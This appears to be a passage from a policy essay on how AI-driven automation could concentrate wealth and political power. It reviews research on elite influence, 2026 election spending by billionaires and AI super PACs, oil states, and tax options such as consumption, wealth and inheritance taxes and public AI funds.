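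The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Branham and colleagues count majorities, while Gilens and Page also use differences in the level of support. If 60 percent of the middle and 75 percent of the rich favour a bill and it passes, both groups have won, but Gilens and Page's model may attribute the outcome to the extra support among the rich. It is also hard for any model to separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so closely correlated (0.94 before adjusting for survey error). Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to argue that the middle class could be as influential as the affluent without the model detecting it. Gilens replied that this criticism was misplaced.

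Gilens had earlier tried to avoid the problem by looking only at policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this step produced a false result. A reader's comment under Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”* (2026) shows how that can happen, using an example with four policies and officials who give the poor and the rich equal weight.

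| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, more support from the poor goes with a better chance of passing. But a researcher who keeps only B and C, where the groups disagree, sees support among the poor rise from 30 to 70 percent while the chance of passing stays at 50 percent. The poor then seem to have no influence, although officials give them half the say. Suppose also that, for some separate reason, policies with more support from the rich than from the poor pass a little more often, so that B has a 60 percent chance and C a 40 percent chance. Support from the rich then seems to help a policy, while support from the poor seems to hurt it.

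Enns found this kind of pattern in Gilens's data. Gelman, a statistician, asked him whether the extra chance of passing for policies the rich prefer is just what people mean when they say the rich have more influence. Enns answered that the pattern also made some policies that most affluent people opposed more likely to pass, as long as the poor opposed them even more. That is a strange advantage for the affluent, but Enns accepts that it might be an advantage for others, such as large companies or billionaires.

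When Enns treated the public as a single group, its opinions predicted policy at least as strongly as the positions of business groups did. Ordinary Americans therefore probably have some influence. The evidence still supports the claim that richer people have more, though how much more is uncertain. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that policy tends to reflect the preferences of the rich better, but that the gap is much wider when researchers put several income groups into one model. The gap was no larger for economic policy than for other policy, and it was smaller in the United States than in other rich democracies. If campaign donations were the main cause, one would expect a larger gap for economic policy and in the United States.

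None of this work includes data on the people AI might make powerful. The households Gilens and Page counted as affluent had incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn as much as a family at the 90th percentile. Gilens and Page suspected that truly wealthy people had more influence than their figures suggested, but had no data on them.

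Agreement between the middle and the rich may also depend on how both groups live now. Most of them earn wages and worry about losing a job. If most people lived on government payments and a few lived on capital, the two groups might disagree much more often about taxes, payments and regulation. Most people would then seldom get the policies they want just because influential people want them too, so it would matter far more who really had the influence.

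### What political money bought in 2026

The very rich do leave a record of their donations. In *Billionaires Buying Elections*, written for a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, Welch (2026) counts over $1.7 billion from 170 billionaire families by 28 August, compared with $1 billion in the whole 2022 midterm cycle. In *The midterm billionaire war as America’s oligarchs pick sides*, Mesa (2026) puts the total from the 50 largest donors and organizations at $2.77 billion. Elon Musk gave $446 million of that, mostly to support one Senate candidate in Texas. This was about 0.05 percent of his fortune, the same fraction as a $100 donation from a family with $200,000.

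The technology industry has increased its donations even faster. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent barely $2 million on the 2022 midterms. By May 2026 the firm and its founders had spent more than $115 million, and by the end of July OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife had given $50 million. Much of Andreessen Horowitz's money went to super PACs, committees that can take donations of any size, whereas an individual can give a candidate only $3,500 per election.

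In November the Democrats won control of Congress, helped by voters' opposition to AI data centres, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Yet the Republicans had been about $400 million ahead in total spending, including spending by outside groups. Of the first twelve competitive races decided in which cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had spent money, the super PACs' side lost nine, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

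Nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the money, and some might have lost by more. Another common mistake is to credit money whenever the bigger spender wins. Lake (2026), in *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash*, reports that the bigger spender wins up to 90 percent of the time, but strategists in both parties think that money follows likely winners more than it creates them. The economist Steven Levitt tested this in 1994 by comparing repeat House of Representatives races between the same two candidates, whose appeal to voters stayed roughly constant. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars won a candidate less than a third of 1 percent of the vote.

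Political spending can be worthwhile for a very rich donor even if it has only a small effect. Sergey Brin spent about $102 million against California's Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of the state's billionaires. The tax on a $200 billion fortune would be $10 billion, so spending $102 million makes financial sense if it lowers the chance of the tax by about one percentage point. Donors like this can have good reason to keep spending even if they lose most of the time.

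Money can also change policy without changing who wins. In June, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a bill to regulate AI, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The two main networks of AI super PACs had spent $50.7 million across all primaries, including $21.3 million for or against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the news site The Intercept. He might have lost anyway, and he said that the spending drew attention to AI. But any legislator thinking of writing a similar bill now knows that AI super PACs might spend heavily against them. If some decide not to write one, election results won't show that effect.

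The super PACs' choice of races also suggests that they wanted more than to win them. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White likewise found that most of the races the crypto and AI groups spent money on were for safe seats. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win can't affect the result, but it may make the winner more willing to listen to the donor afterwards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

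There is good experimental evidence that political donations help people get access to senior officials. In a study published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices to meet with the group's members. The group told some offices that the people attending were donors and others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. However, the study did not test whether the meetings affected legislation, and the donors were not billionaires.

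The cryptocurrency industry is a more suggestive case. In 2024 its super PACs spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had been sceptical of the industry. He lost, and in 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins that the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Brown might have lost without the spending, since Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points, but it may still have influenced the senators who saw it.

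### Unequal countries and eroding democracies

A richer elite might also harm democracy indirectly, by making other people angry. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 countries between 1995 and 2020 and found 23 episodes of democratic erosion in 22 countries. In democratic erosion, an elected leader weakens the courts, the press, the legislature or the election system.

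Their simplest model predicts a country's risk of being in such an episode in a given year from its Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.934 − 0.067 × Gini))

Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4, has a risk of 4 percent. The United States, at 38.4, has a little over 8 percent, and South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, has 31 percent. The formula would give about 81 percent for a Gini of 95, the level Trammell and Patel expect after full automation. That Gini is far outside the range Rau and Stokes observed, so the 81 percent is more a sign of the formula's limits than a forecast.

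The link held up in more than 100 versions of the model, including one that compared each country only with itself at other times, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history. National wealth gave only weak and inconsistent protection, and older democracies were no safer than young ones. However, Schechtl (2025) calls the research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most studies compare countries and measure income instead of wealth.

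Rau and Stokes found that the share of wealth owned by the richest 1 percent predicted democratic erosion slightly better than any measure of income. The small difference is unfortunate, because wealth and income measures would give opposite readings for an economy with equal consumption and concentrated ownership. If the government taxed and redistributed heavily, such an economy could have an income Gini as low as Sweden's and far more concentrated wealth than any country in the data.

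Sweden itself is a mild version of that economy. By some estimates its wealth is about as unequally distributed as America's, and one family, the Wallenbergs, controls several of its largest companies, partly through shares with extra votes. It is also one of the world's healthiest democracies, so concentrated ownership and a strong democracy can coexist. But around two thirds of Swedish employees belong to unions, so people who don't own the companies can still shut them down by striking.

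Rau and Stokes's explanation also limits how far their finding applies to comfortable societies. They think inequality leaves many people feeling cheated and deepens hostility between parties, and that ambitious leaders use this anger to attack institutions. In the society Hadshar describes, voters are content because they are getting richer. AI might remove much of the resentment that drives this kind of democratic erosion while leaving other routes to concentrated power open. But the resentment might persist, since people with good incomes can still feel cheated if others own everything.

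### A loop or a coincidence

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, argue that inequality and weak democracy reinforce each other. High inequality weakens democracy through elite influence, corruption, populism and discontent. A weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality through taxes and other policies, so inequality rises further. They fear that a sudden shock, such as AI displacing many workers, could start this cycle quickly and leave a country stuck with much greater inequality and a public with much less say.

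How bad this would be depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that each extra point of inequality weakens democracy enough to add g more points later. Each of those points adds g more, and so on, so that

final rise in inequality = first rise ÷ (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If AI raises the Gini by 5 points and g is 0.2, the rise ends at 6.25 points. If g is 0.5, it ends at 10. If g is 1 or more, it continues until something else stops it. A loop can therefore exist and still be a minor problem.

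A correlation between inequality and weak democracy does not show that each worsens the other in a loop. The decline of trade unions, for instance, could have made incomes less equal and also weakened the parties that kept leaders in check, without either change causing the other. To find a loop, researchers would need a shock to inequality that did not come from politics, such as a new machine that raised inequality more in some regions than in others. They would then check whether institutions weakened in the regions most affected and whether policy changes then raised inequality again. If there is a loop, this second rise should be smaller where institutions were well protected, for example by public funding of election campaigns.

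Existing evidence better supports the claim that inequality erodes democracy than the claim that democratic erosion increases inequality. Rau and Stokes find that inequality predicts erosion, but leaders who erode democracy do not always make incomes less equal. Incomes became more equal in Bolivia under Evo Morales and in Ecuador under Rafael Correa. Even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary have favoured more generous spending than rival parties on the right. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, found that democracies collect more tax than dictatorships, but no reliable effect of democracy on inequality.

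These exceptions are a problem for Bell and Korinek's loop if inequality means income inequality. They are less reassuring about power, because a leader who hands out money while taking over the courts equalizes incomes while concentrating power. The loop might run through ownership and political control while household budgets improve every year. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, describes something similar in the United States, where he sees concentrated wealth as both a cause and an effect of low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement. He thinks AI would have done less harm if it had arrived in the much more equal America of the 1950s.

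Bell and Korinek recommend measures against both parts of the loop, such as steering AI towards helping workers and publicly funding election campaigns. This makes arithmetic sense because the feedback g is the product of two effects, so halving either one halves g.

### Oil money and democracy

Oil states show what can happen when a government doesn't need most of its people to produce its income. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and region. He suggested several reasons. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, so people have less cause to demand a say. They can also pay for larger security forces, and oil can make a country rich without creating the kinds of jobs that lead people to organize.

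In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that oil and mineral wealth makes countries more authoritarian. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it had oil and might well be one today without it, so someone comparing it with Denmark could attribute to oil a difference that has older causes. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, including years before they depended on resources. They found that countries did not tend to become more authoritarian as their reliance on oil or minerals grew, and in many of their tests democracy improved slightly.

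Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's political effect had changed during the long period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to differ before and after this change, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democratic since about 1980.

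This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two findings, although it rests on only a few decades of evidence. Oil seems to have protected rulers once the state controlled the income. Private companies own the leading AI systems today, so a country where AI income stays with shareholders more closely resembles an oil producer before nationalization, when foreign companies had great power over weak governments. It would become more like a modern rentier state if the government came to own the AI companies or live off taxes on them.

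The research on oil is also mainly about whether dictatorships become democracies, whereas people in rich countries with advanced AI would be trying to keep a vote they already have.

### Rich without a vote

The Gulf monarchies are the clearest examples of high consumption with little political voice. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates get free schooling and health care, help with housing and, often, a well-paid government job, and they pay no income tax. Neither country lets its citizens choose the government. Qataris elected most of an advisory council for the first time in 2021. In 2024 the emir held a referendum on ending these elections, and about 90 percent of voters approved. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the region, but its emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years.

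Most of these citizens never had much of a vote to lose, so their countries aren't direct evidence of how a democracy would end. Kuwait's merchants are a closer comparison because they once had political influence. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how the ruling family depended on pearl traders for taxes and loans before oil. When the ruler raised taxes too far around 1910, leading merchants moved to Bahrain until he gave way. In 1938 merchants forced a later ruler, Ahmad al-Jaber, to accept an elected council, though it lasted only months. After oil exports began in 1946, the rulers no longer needed the merchants' money. The rulers gave the merchants contracts and protection from foreign competitors, and the merchants largely withdrew from politics and grew richer than before.

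The merchants are a small group, and they didn't lose all their political influence, since some of their families went on to sit in Kuwait's parliament. Still, they show that people can become richer while losing an important source of political influence, and may accept that bargain.

Drago and Laine expect governments that live on AI income to neglect their citizens, but the Gulf's oil-funded governments have supported theirs generously for half a century, partly out of fear of unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending, and Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500. Bahrain promised each family a similar sum, but large protests broke out anyway, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent troops and police to support the monarchy.

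### Who still did the work

Oil states have always needed workers and soldiers. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah had a great deal of oil money and one of the largest armies in the region, but he left the country in January 1979, and the army declared itself neutral the following month. Saudi oil workers also went on strike in 1953 and 1956, and the king responded by banning strikes.

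The Gulf governments later reduced this risk by bringing in foreigners. About nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not citizens, and either government can deport a foreign worker who organizes a strike. Bahrain has recruited many of its police and soldiers from countries such as Pakistan. For a Qatari citizen, this resembles an automated economy, because people with no political rights do most of the work and he doesn't have to persuade them.

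Foreign labor in the Gulf is still a poor stand-in for full automation. Foreign workers can leave, and their home governments can complain about their treatment. Citizens fill many of the senior posts in the ministries and the army, so a ruler who alienated enough of them would struggle to govern. AI that also did the work of officials and soldiers would remove those limits. Gulf citizens have lived comfortably without a vote, but this is a reason to expect similar comfort under full automation only if their rulers' generosity didn't depend on needing them as officials and soldiers.

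Norwegian men gained the vote in 1898 and women in 1913, decades before companies found the country's first big oil field in 1969. Parliament later put the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Governments aim to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, so the money supplements ordinary taxes and hasn't replaced them. Norway shows that a democracy with strong institutions can manage a huge windfall, but it doesn't show that citizens would keep control if the government stopped needing their work and taxes.

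Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when it already depended heavily on oil, and remained one for about four decades. Despite this early start, Rau and Stokes count it among the countries whose democracies eroded, and it was an autocracy by the end of the period they studied. Its oil income fell sharply in the 1980s, before Hugo Chávez came to power, so the voters who elected him were responding partly to the loss of comfort.

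### Why rulers shared power

In nineteenth-century Europe, small groups of rich men gave the vote to people who had no political rights. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, explains this as a way to make a promise of future payments believable. The rich could have bought off angry workers with money, but workers could threaten a revolt only at certain moments, and the payments might have stopped once the danger passed.

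Suppose each worker would gain $300 from a successful revolt, after allowing for the risks, and the government can afford to pay each of them $100 a year. If workers could revolt in any of the next ten years, they can expect ten payments, or $1,000, and have no reason to revolt. If they can revolt only this year, they can count on only one payment of $100. The government may promise the other nine, but it will have no reason to keep its word. Giving workers the vote solves this, because they can then set taxes themselves in the years when they can't revolt.

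In this model, rulers share power when the threat of revolt is serious but occasional. If the threat is constant, they can meet it with money alone. This fits Oman and some of its neighbours, where rulers who feared revolt built welfare states and kept control. If there is no threat, rulers have no reason to offer money or power. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could move a country towards having no threat of revolt, and then even people's material comfort would depend on the rulers' goodwill.

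Some evidence supports the model. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in nearby countries, which gave rulers new reason to fear one at home. Governments also had a motive to extend the vote when they needed soldiers. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. Both motives would weaken if machines did the work and the fighting.

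Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico propose a motive that might last longer. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), they argue that a small electorate encourages politicians to win by handing favours to a few people, and that many rich men in Victorian Britain preferred a larger electorate because it would make politicians spend on things like clean water. Rich people who don't get those favours may want voters as allies. The AI industry is already divided in this way. Public First, a super PAC network that favours regulating AI, welcomed the defeats of candidates backed by its rival, Leading the Future, in November. But Victorian factory owners lived in the same cities as everyone else and could catch cholera too. AI owners with their own AI doctors, guards and water supply would have less to gain from a government that served the public.

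## Taxes that equalize consumption and taxes that spread ownership

A government could itself bring about equal consumption alongside concentrated wealth by taxing everything people consume at one flat rate and sharing out the revenue equally. Many economists admire this kind of tax.

In a Y = AK economy, where machines do all the work, Trammell and Patel accept that this tax would not discourage saving. Suppose the rate is 100 percent, so that $1 of goods costs $2, and savings earn 10 percent a year. Someone with $100 can buy $50 of goods today or $55 next year. Without the tax, she could buy $100 of goods today or $110 next year. Waiting gets her 10 percent more either way, so the tax gives her no new reason to spend now. A 50 percent tax on income from savings would cut the reward for waiting to 5 percent. The argument holds only if the consumption tax rate never changes, because people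 who expected an increase would hurry to spend before it came.

If a tax doesn't reduce the return on saving, the people who save the most can still come to own a growing share of wealth. Trammell and Patel think that the payments would slow the concentration of capital, but that a few people would still end up owning all of it.

### How equal consumption could get

Suppose a tiny group owns all the capital in an economy, worth $1 trillion, and earns 10 percent on it, or $100 billion a year. The owners reinvest $90 billion and spend $10 billion. With a 100 percent consumption tax, their $10 billion buys $5 billion of goods, and the other $5 billion goes to the government, which pays it out equally. Everyone else spends the payments, and the government collects half of that money as tax and pays it out again. Eventually the government pays out $10 billion a year, which buys everyone else $5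 billion of goods, as much as the owners consume.

For a tax of t dollars on each dollar of goods, the general result is

non-owner's consumption = average consumption × t ÷ (1 + t)

consumption Gini ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + t)

| Tax rate | Non-owner's consumption, as a share of the average | Consumption Gini | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.80 | near 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.50 | near 1 |
| 400% | 80% | 0.20 | near 1 |

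Denmark's value-added tax is 25 percent. Matching the official American consumption Gini of about 0.32 would take a rate of a little over 200 percent.

These figures assume that the owners are a negligible part of the population, that nobody else has wages or savings, that everyone else spends the whole payment and that nobody evades the tax. If some people saved part of their payments, wealth would be less concentrated, at least at first.

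The consumption Gini does not depend on how much the owners spend. If they spent $1 billion a year instead of $10 billion, the Gini would still be 0.5, but everyone else would have a tenth as much to live on. Other people would get the money later, with interest, if the owners eventually spent it, but some owners never intend to spend it.

### The same living standards with different owners

A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect on everyone's consumption as a one-time tax on existing capital plus a tax on wages, both at the rate t ÷ (1 + t). Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove this for a government that can save the proceeds and pay them out over time. In an economy without wages, the consumption tax is equivalent to the one-time capital tax alone.

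In the example, the government could therefore take half of the owners' capital once and put it in a public fund. The fund and the owners would each earn $50 billion and reinvest $45 billion. The owners would spend their remaining $5 billion, and the fund would pay its $5 billion to everyone else. Consumption and investment would be the same as under the 100 percent consumption tax, but after a year the owners would have $545 billion of capital instead of $1,090 billion.

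A consumption tax can halve the number of yachts an owner can buy, just as losing half his capital would, but it does not reduce the number of companies he can buy. The tax therefore does not reduce the influence his fortune gives him in business or politics.

Governments seldom choose the one-time levy, partly because savers may not believe it is the last. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) explains why a government might break its promise. Before people have saved, it wants to promise not to tax their savings. Once they have saved, taking the money can't undo their decision, so breaking the promise seems harmless. Japan did impose a one-time tax in 1946–47, with a top rate of 90 percent, but it had just lost a war. Hemel adds that low taxes on capital may not reassure savers either, because growing inequality can increase pressure for a much larger seizure later. An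 unexpected consumption tax has a similar problem, since it reduces what existing savings will buy.

### Consumption taxes first, taxes on AI later

Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes for the period when AI is displacing workers but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages will raise less as labour's share falls. In their model,

maximum revenue from labour taxes ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

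where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, labour taxes can raise up to 46 percent of output when capital's share is 40 percent, but less than 10 percent when it is 90 percent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5 percent could replace every one of them.

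Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that households buy, such as chatbot subscriptions or robot cleaning, but not the chips and robots that firms use for production, because taxing those discourages investment. When consumption tax rates are high, people evade the tax or do more for themselves at home, such as washing dishes by hand because the tax has made dishwashers expensive. A rate of several hundred percent would also give a business owner a strong reason to have the company buy his private jet. Where such problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on income from capital, even though it would slow growth.

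At a later stage, AI systems might own most of the capital and reinvest nearly all of what they produce. Human owners who already had everything they wanted would also reinvest nearly all of what their capital produced. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves a smaller tree. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year. If people care more about steady consumption over time, and AI capital would grow 20 percent a year without the tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

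At that growth rate, a 4 percent tax would let the capital, and so the yearly revenue, grow about 17-fold in twenty years. An 11 percent tax would bring in almost three times as much at the start, but its revenue would grow only about fourfold. Both projections hold only if a government with no other important source of revenue could still make the owners of all the capital pay.

### Taxing fortunes and inheritances

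Trammell and Patel want taxes that take a larger share from larger fortunes. In the earlier example of unequal saving, an annual tax of about 3.7 percent on the high savers' wealth would slow its growth from 9 percent to 5 percent, the same rate as everyone else's. The high savers' share of wealth would stay at 35 percent instead of reaching 78 percent in fifty years.

If recipients spent all the revenue, the economy would have only about a third as much capital after fifty years as it would without the tax. But all of the missing capital would have belonged to the high savers. Other people would own as much as before and have the revenue to spend as well, because in this economy extra machines don't raise anyone's wages.

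Owners may also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. He then puts all his new investment in the other country. If capital returns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of his capital as the other after about eight years. If capital returns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Robot factories would not need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters or space.

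Countries can resist tax havens by acting together. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. Switzerland was small enough to threaten, but a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less, since about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. But an inheritance tax collects nothing until the owner dies, which would be a serious weakness if AI greatly extended lives. Trammell and Patel also discuss requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would limit the largest fortunes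 by making their owners consume more.

### Public funds and universal shares

Korinek and Lockwood see public stakes in AI companies as a kind of insurance. The stakes would earn little if AI disappointed and a great deal if it transformed the economy, which is when tax revenue from wages would collapse.

Anthropic researcher Saffron Huang and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI want to spread ownership before AI makes its owners powerful enough to refuse. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, they suggest a national fund that could sell bonds to citizens, tax AI profits or take shares from companies. For example, a trucking company might hand over shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and its former drivers would receive some of those shares.

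A public fund can also concentrate power in the government. If it held most of the voting shares in AI companies, ministers could decide what the companies built and whom they served, and dividends could fund the government instead of taxes. Trammell and Patel write that if equal incomes were the only goal, the state might as well own everything and let AI entrepreneurs compete to run it. In their view, the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is presumably to spread power.

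A fund can avoid this by not voting its shares, but then the company's existing managers and founders keep control. When the American government took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Governments could instead give shares directly to individuals. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell suggested raising money with a broad tax, buying shares and giving them to everyone, which would avoid seizing one company just because it was famous. Imas thought it would be difficult to choose the shares, and Patel gave the example of Anthropic becoming worthless while an obscure robotics firm took over the economy. A fund covering the whole stock market would reduce this risk but would still miss most private companies. Imas also pointed out that shares take years to pay off, so people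 who lose their jobs soon would need something quicker, such as a negative income tax, which pays people whose incomes are low.

People might also sell their shares. Trammell and Patel think a government might have to limit how fast poorer people spend their capital, since these people and their heirs would depend on it permanently.

| Policy | Consumption | Ownership | Control of AI companies | Main costs |
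|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat consumption tax, paid out equally | Can become nearly equal | Keeps concentrating | Stays with owners | Evasion at high rates |
| Progressive capital tax, paid out equally | Becomes more equal | Can stop concentrating | Changes only if owners sell voting shares | Slower growth, capital flight |
| Inheritance tax, paid out equally | Becomes more equal slowly | Spreads once a generation | Changes only if heirs sell voting shares | Trusts and long lives weaken it |
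| Public fund | Becomes more equal as dividends arrive | Shifts to the state | Shifts to the state if the fund votes | More power for the government |
| Universal shares | Becomes more equal as dividends arrive | Spreads to individuals | Mostly stays with founders and fund managers | Poor choice of shares, early sales |

Governments and AI companies have so far done little of this. Since July 2026 the American government has offered $1,000 in an investment account to each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. With about 3.6 million births a year, these deposits buy less than 0.01 percent of American listed shares annually. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In his January essay, Dario Amodei called for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and said that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give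 away 80 percent of their wealth. Such gifts would reduce the founders' fortunes, but the founders would choose who received the money.

### California's billionaire tax

California came close to taxing its largest fortunes in November 2026. Proposition 40, which Sergey Brin spent heavily to defeat, would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires, payable over five years. The measure's wording, in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, set aside 90 percent of the revenue for health care and the rest for education and food. Because the state would have spent the money on services rather than shares, the tax would have done much more for poorer people's consumption than for their ownership of assets.

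Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimated in *California Billionaires* that the tax would raise about $100 billion. They counted 250 billionaires in the state with a total of $2.3 trillion, about half of California's annual output. These fortunes grew 31 percent in 2025, and at that pace they would make up a 5 percent loss in a little over two months. Saez advised the campaign without pay, but the official forecast did not contradict the estimate. In *Proposition 40*, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

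The measure might also have affected control. One clause presumed that a person's share of a business was at least as large as their share of its votes. The columnist Justin Fox argued in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket* (2026) that this could push the rate far above 5 percent for founders such as Sergey Brin. Brin and Larry Page's share of Alphabet's votes is more than four times their share of its profits, so on this reading the tax would have taken about 21 percent of their stake.

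The Tax Foundation, a critic of the measure, warned that the rule could break up controlling interests. People who worry more about control than about profits might have welcomed that. But Boll and colleagues treat the Tax Foundation's reading of the rule as a misunderstanding, and no court will now have to decide which reading is correct.

California voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The money may not have been decisive, because Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed the tax, warning that it would not solve the state's budget problems.

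Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). Legislators cannot override the ban, but voters can repeal it, so even this ban gives savers no permanent protection. The health workers' union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028.

Taxes on high incomes did better. California extended one, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for people with higher incomes. These taxes take little from the largest fortunes, because the owners can avoid selling their shares. From 2019 to 2025, Page, Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang together reported taxable gains equal to 1.6 percent of the growth in their wealth. In three of those years, Page and Brin sold no Alphabet shares, received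 no dividends and each took a salary of $1.

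## Which measures would reveal a concentration of power

Larry Page and Sergey Brin could outvote all the other shareholders of Alphabet, one of the world's leading AI developers, even in years when Page's income from the company was $1. Income statistics are a poor guide to that kind of power. A better indicator would measure the ability to make decisions for other people, change early enough for someone to act, and use data that somebody already collects.

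### Why consumption figures miss influence

Kenworthy (2026), in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, lists five ways rich people and their companies can turn money into influence: donating to campaigns, running for office, lobbying, funding groups that pressure politicians, and shaping ideas by paying for research or buying media outlets. Hardly any of this counts as the rich person's own consumption. A company's spending on lobbying is a business cost. The American spending survey asks households about political donations, but it groups them with alimony and gifts to churches, and researchers who study consumption usually leave that category out.

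Adding political spending to consumption data would hardly help reveal a concentration of power, because political influence costs very little compared with food and rent. Campaigns and political groups had raised about $9.8 billion for the 2026 elections by early October, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026). Americans consume roughly $20 trillion a year, or $40 trillion over a two-year election cycle. Counting all $9.8 billion as one person's consumption would raise a consumption Gini of 0.3200 to about 0.3202. The Bureau of Labor Statistics shifted its own estimate by 0.011 in 2024 just by changing its methods.

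### Two countries with the same consumption Gini

Suppose two countries both have a consumption Gini of 0.30. In the open country, most families own shares, most adults work, and governments regularly lose elections. In the closed country, a few hundred people own all the capital, machines do all the work, and the owners choose the candidates. Its government charges a flat consumption tax of about 233 percent and pays everyone an equal share of the revenue, which lowers the Gini to 0.30.

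| Indicator | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption Gini | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Richest 1 percent's share of wealth | 20% | nearly 100% |
| Votes in the leading AI developer held by its two largest voters | 10% | 100% |
| Largest developer's share of AI computing capacity | 15% | 90% |
| Government revenue paid by everyone outside the richest 1 percent | 70% | 70% |
| The same, counting only taxes on income they earned themselves | 60% | 0% |
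| Political donations that come from the 100 largest donors | 15% | 5% |
| Experts' rating of how equally rich and poor share power (0 to 4) | 3 | 0 |

The closed country could easily look like the more equal one. Its few hundred owners consume 30 percent of everything, and consumption is equal among everyone else. A household survey that missed the owners would give a consumption Gini of 0.

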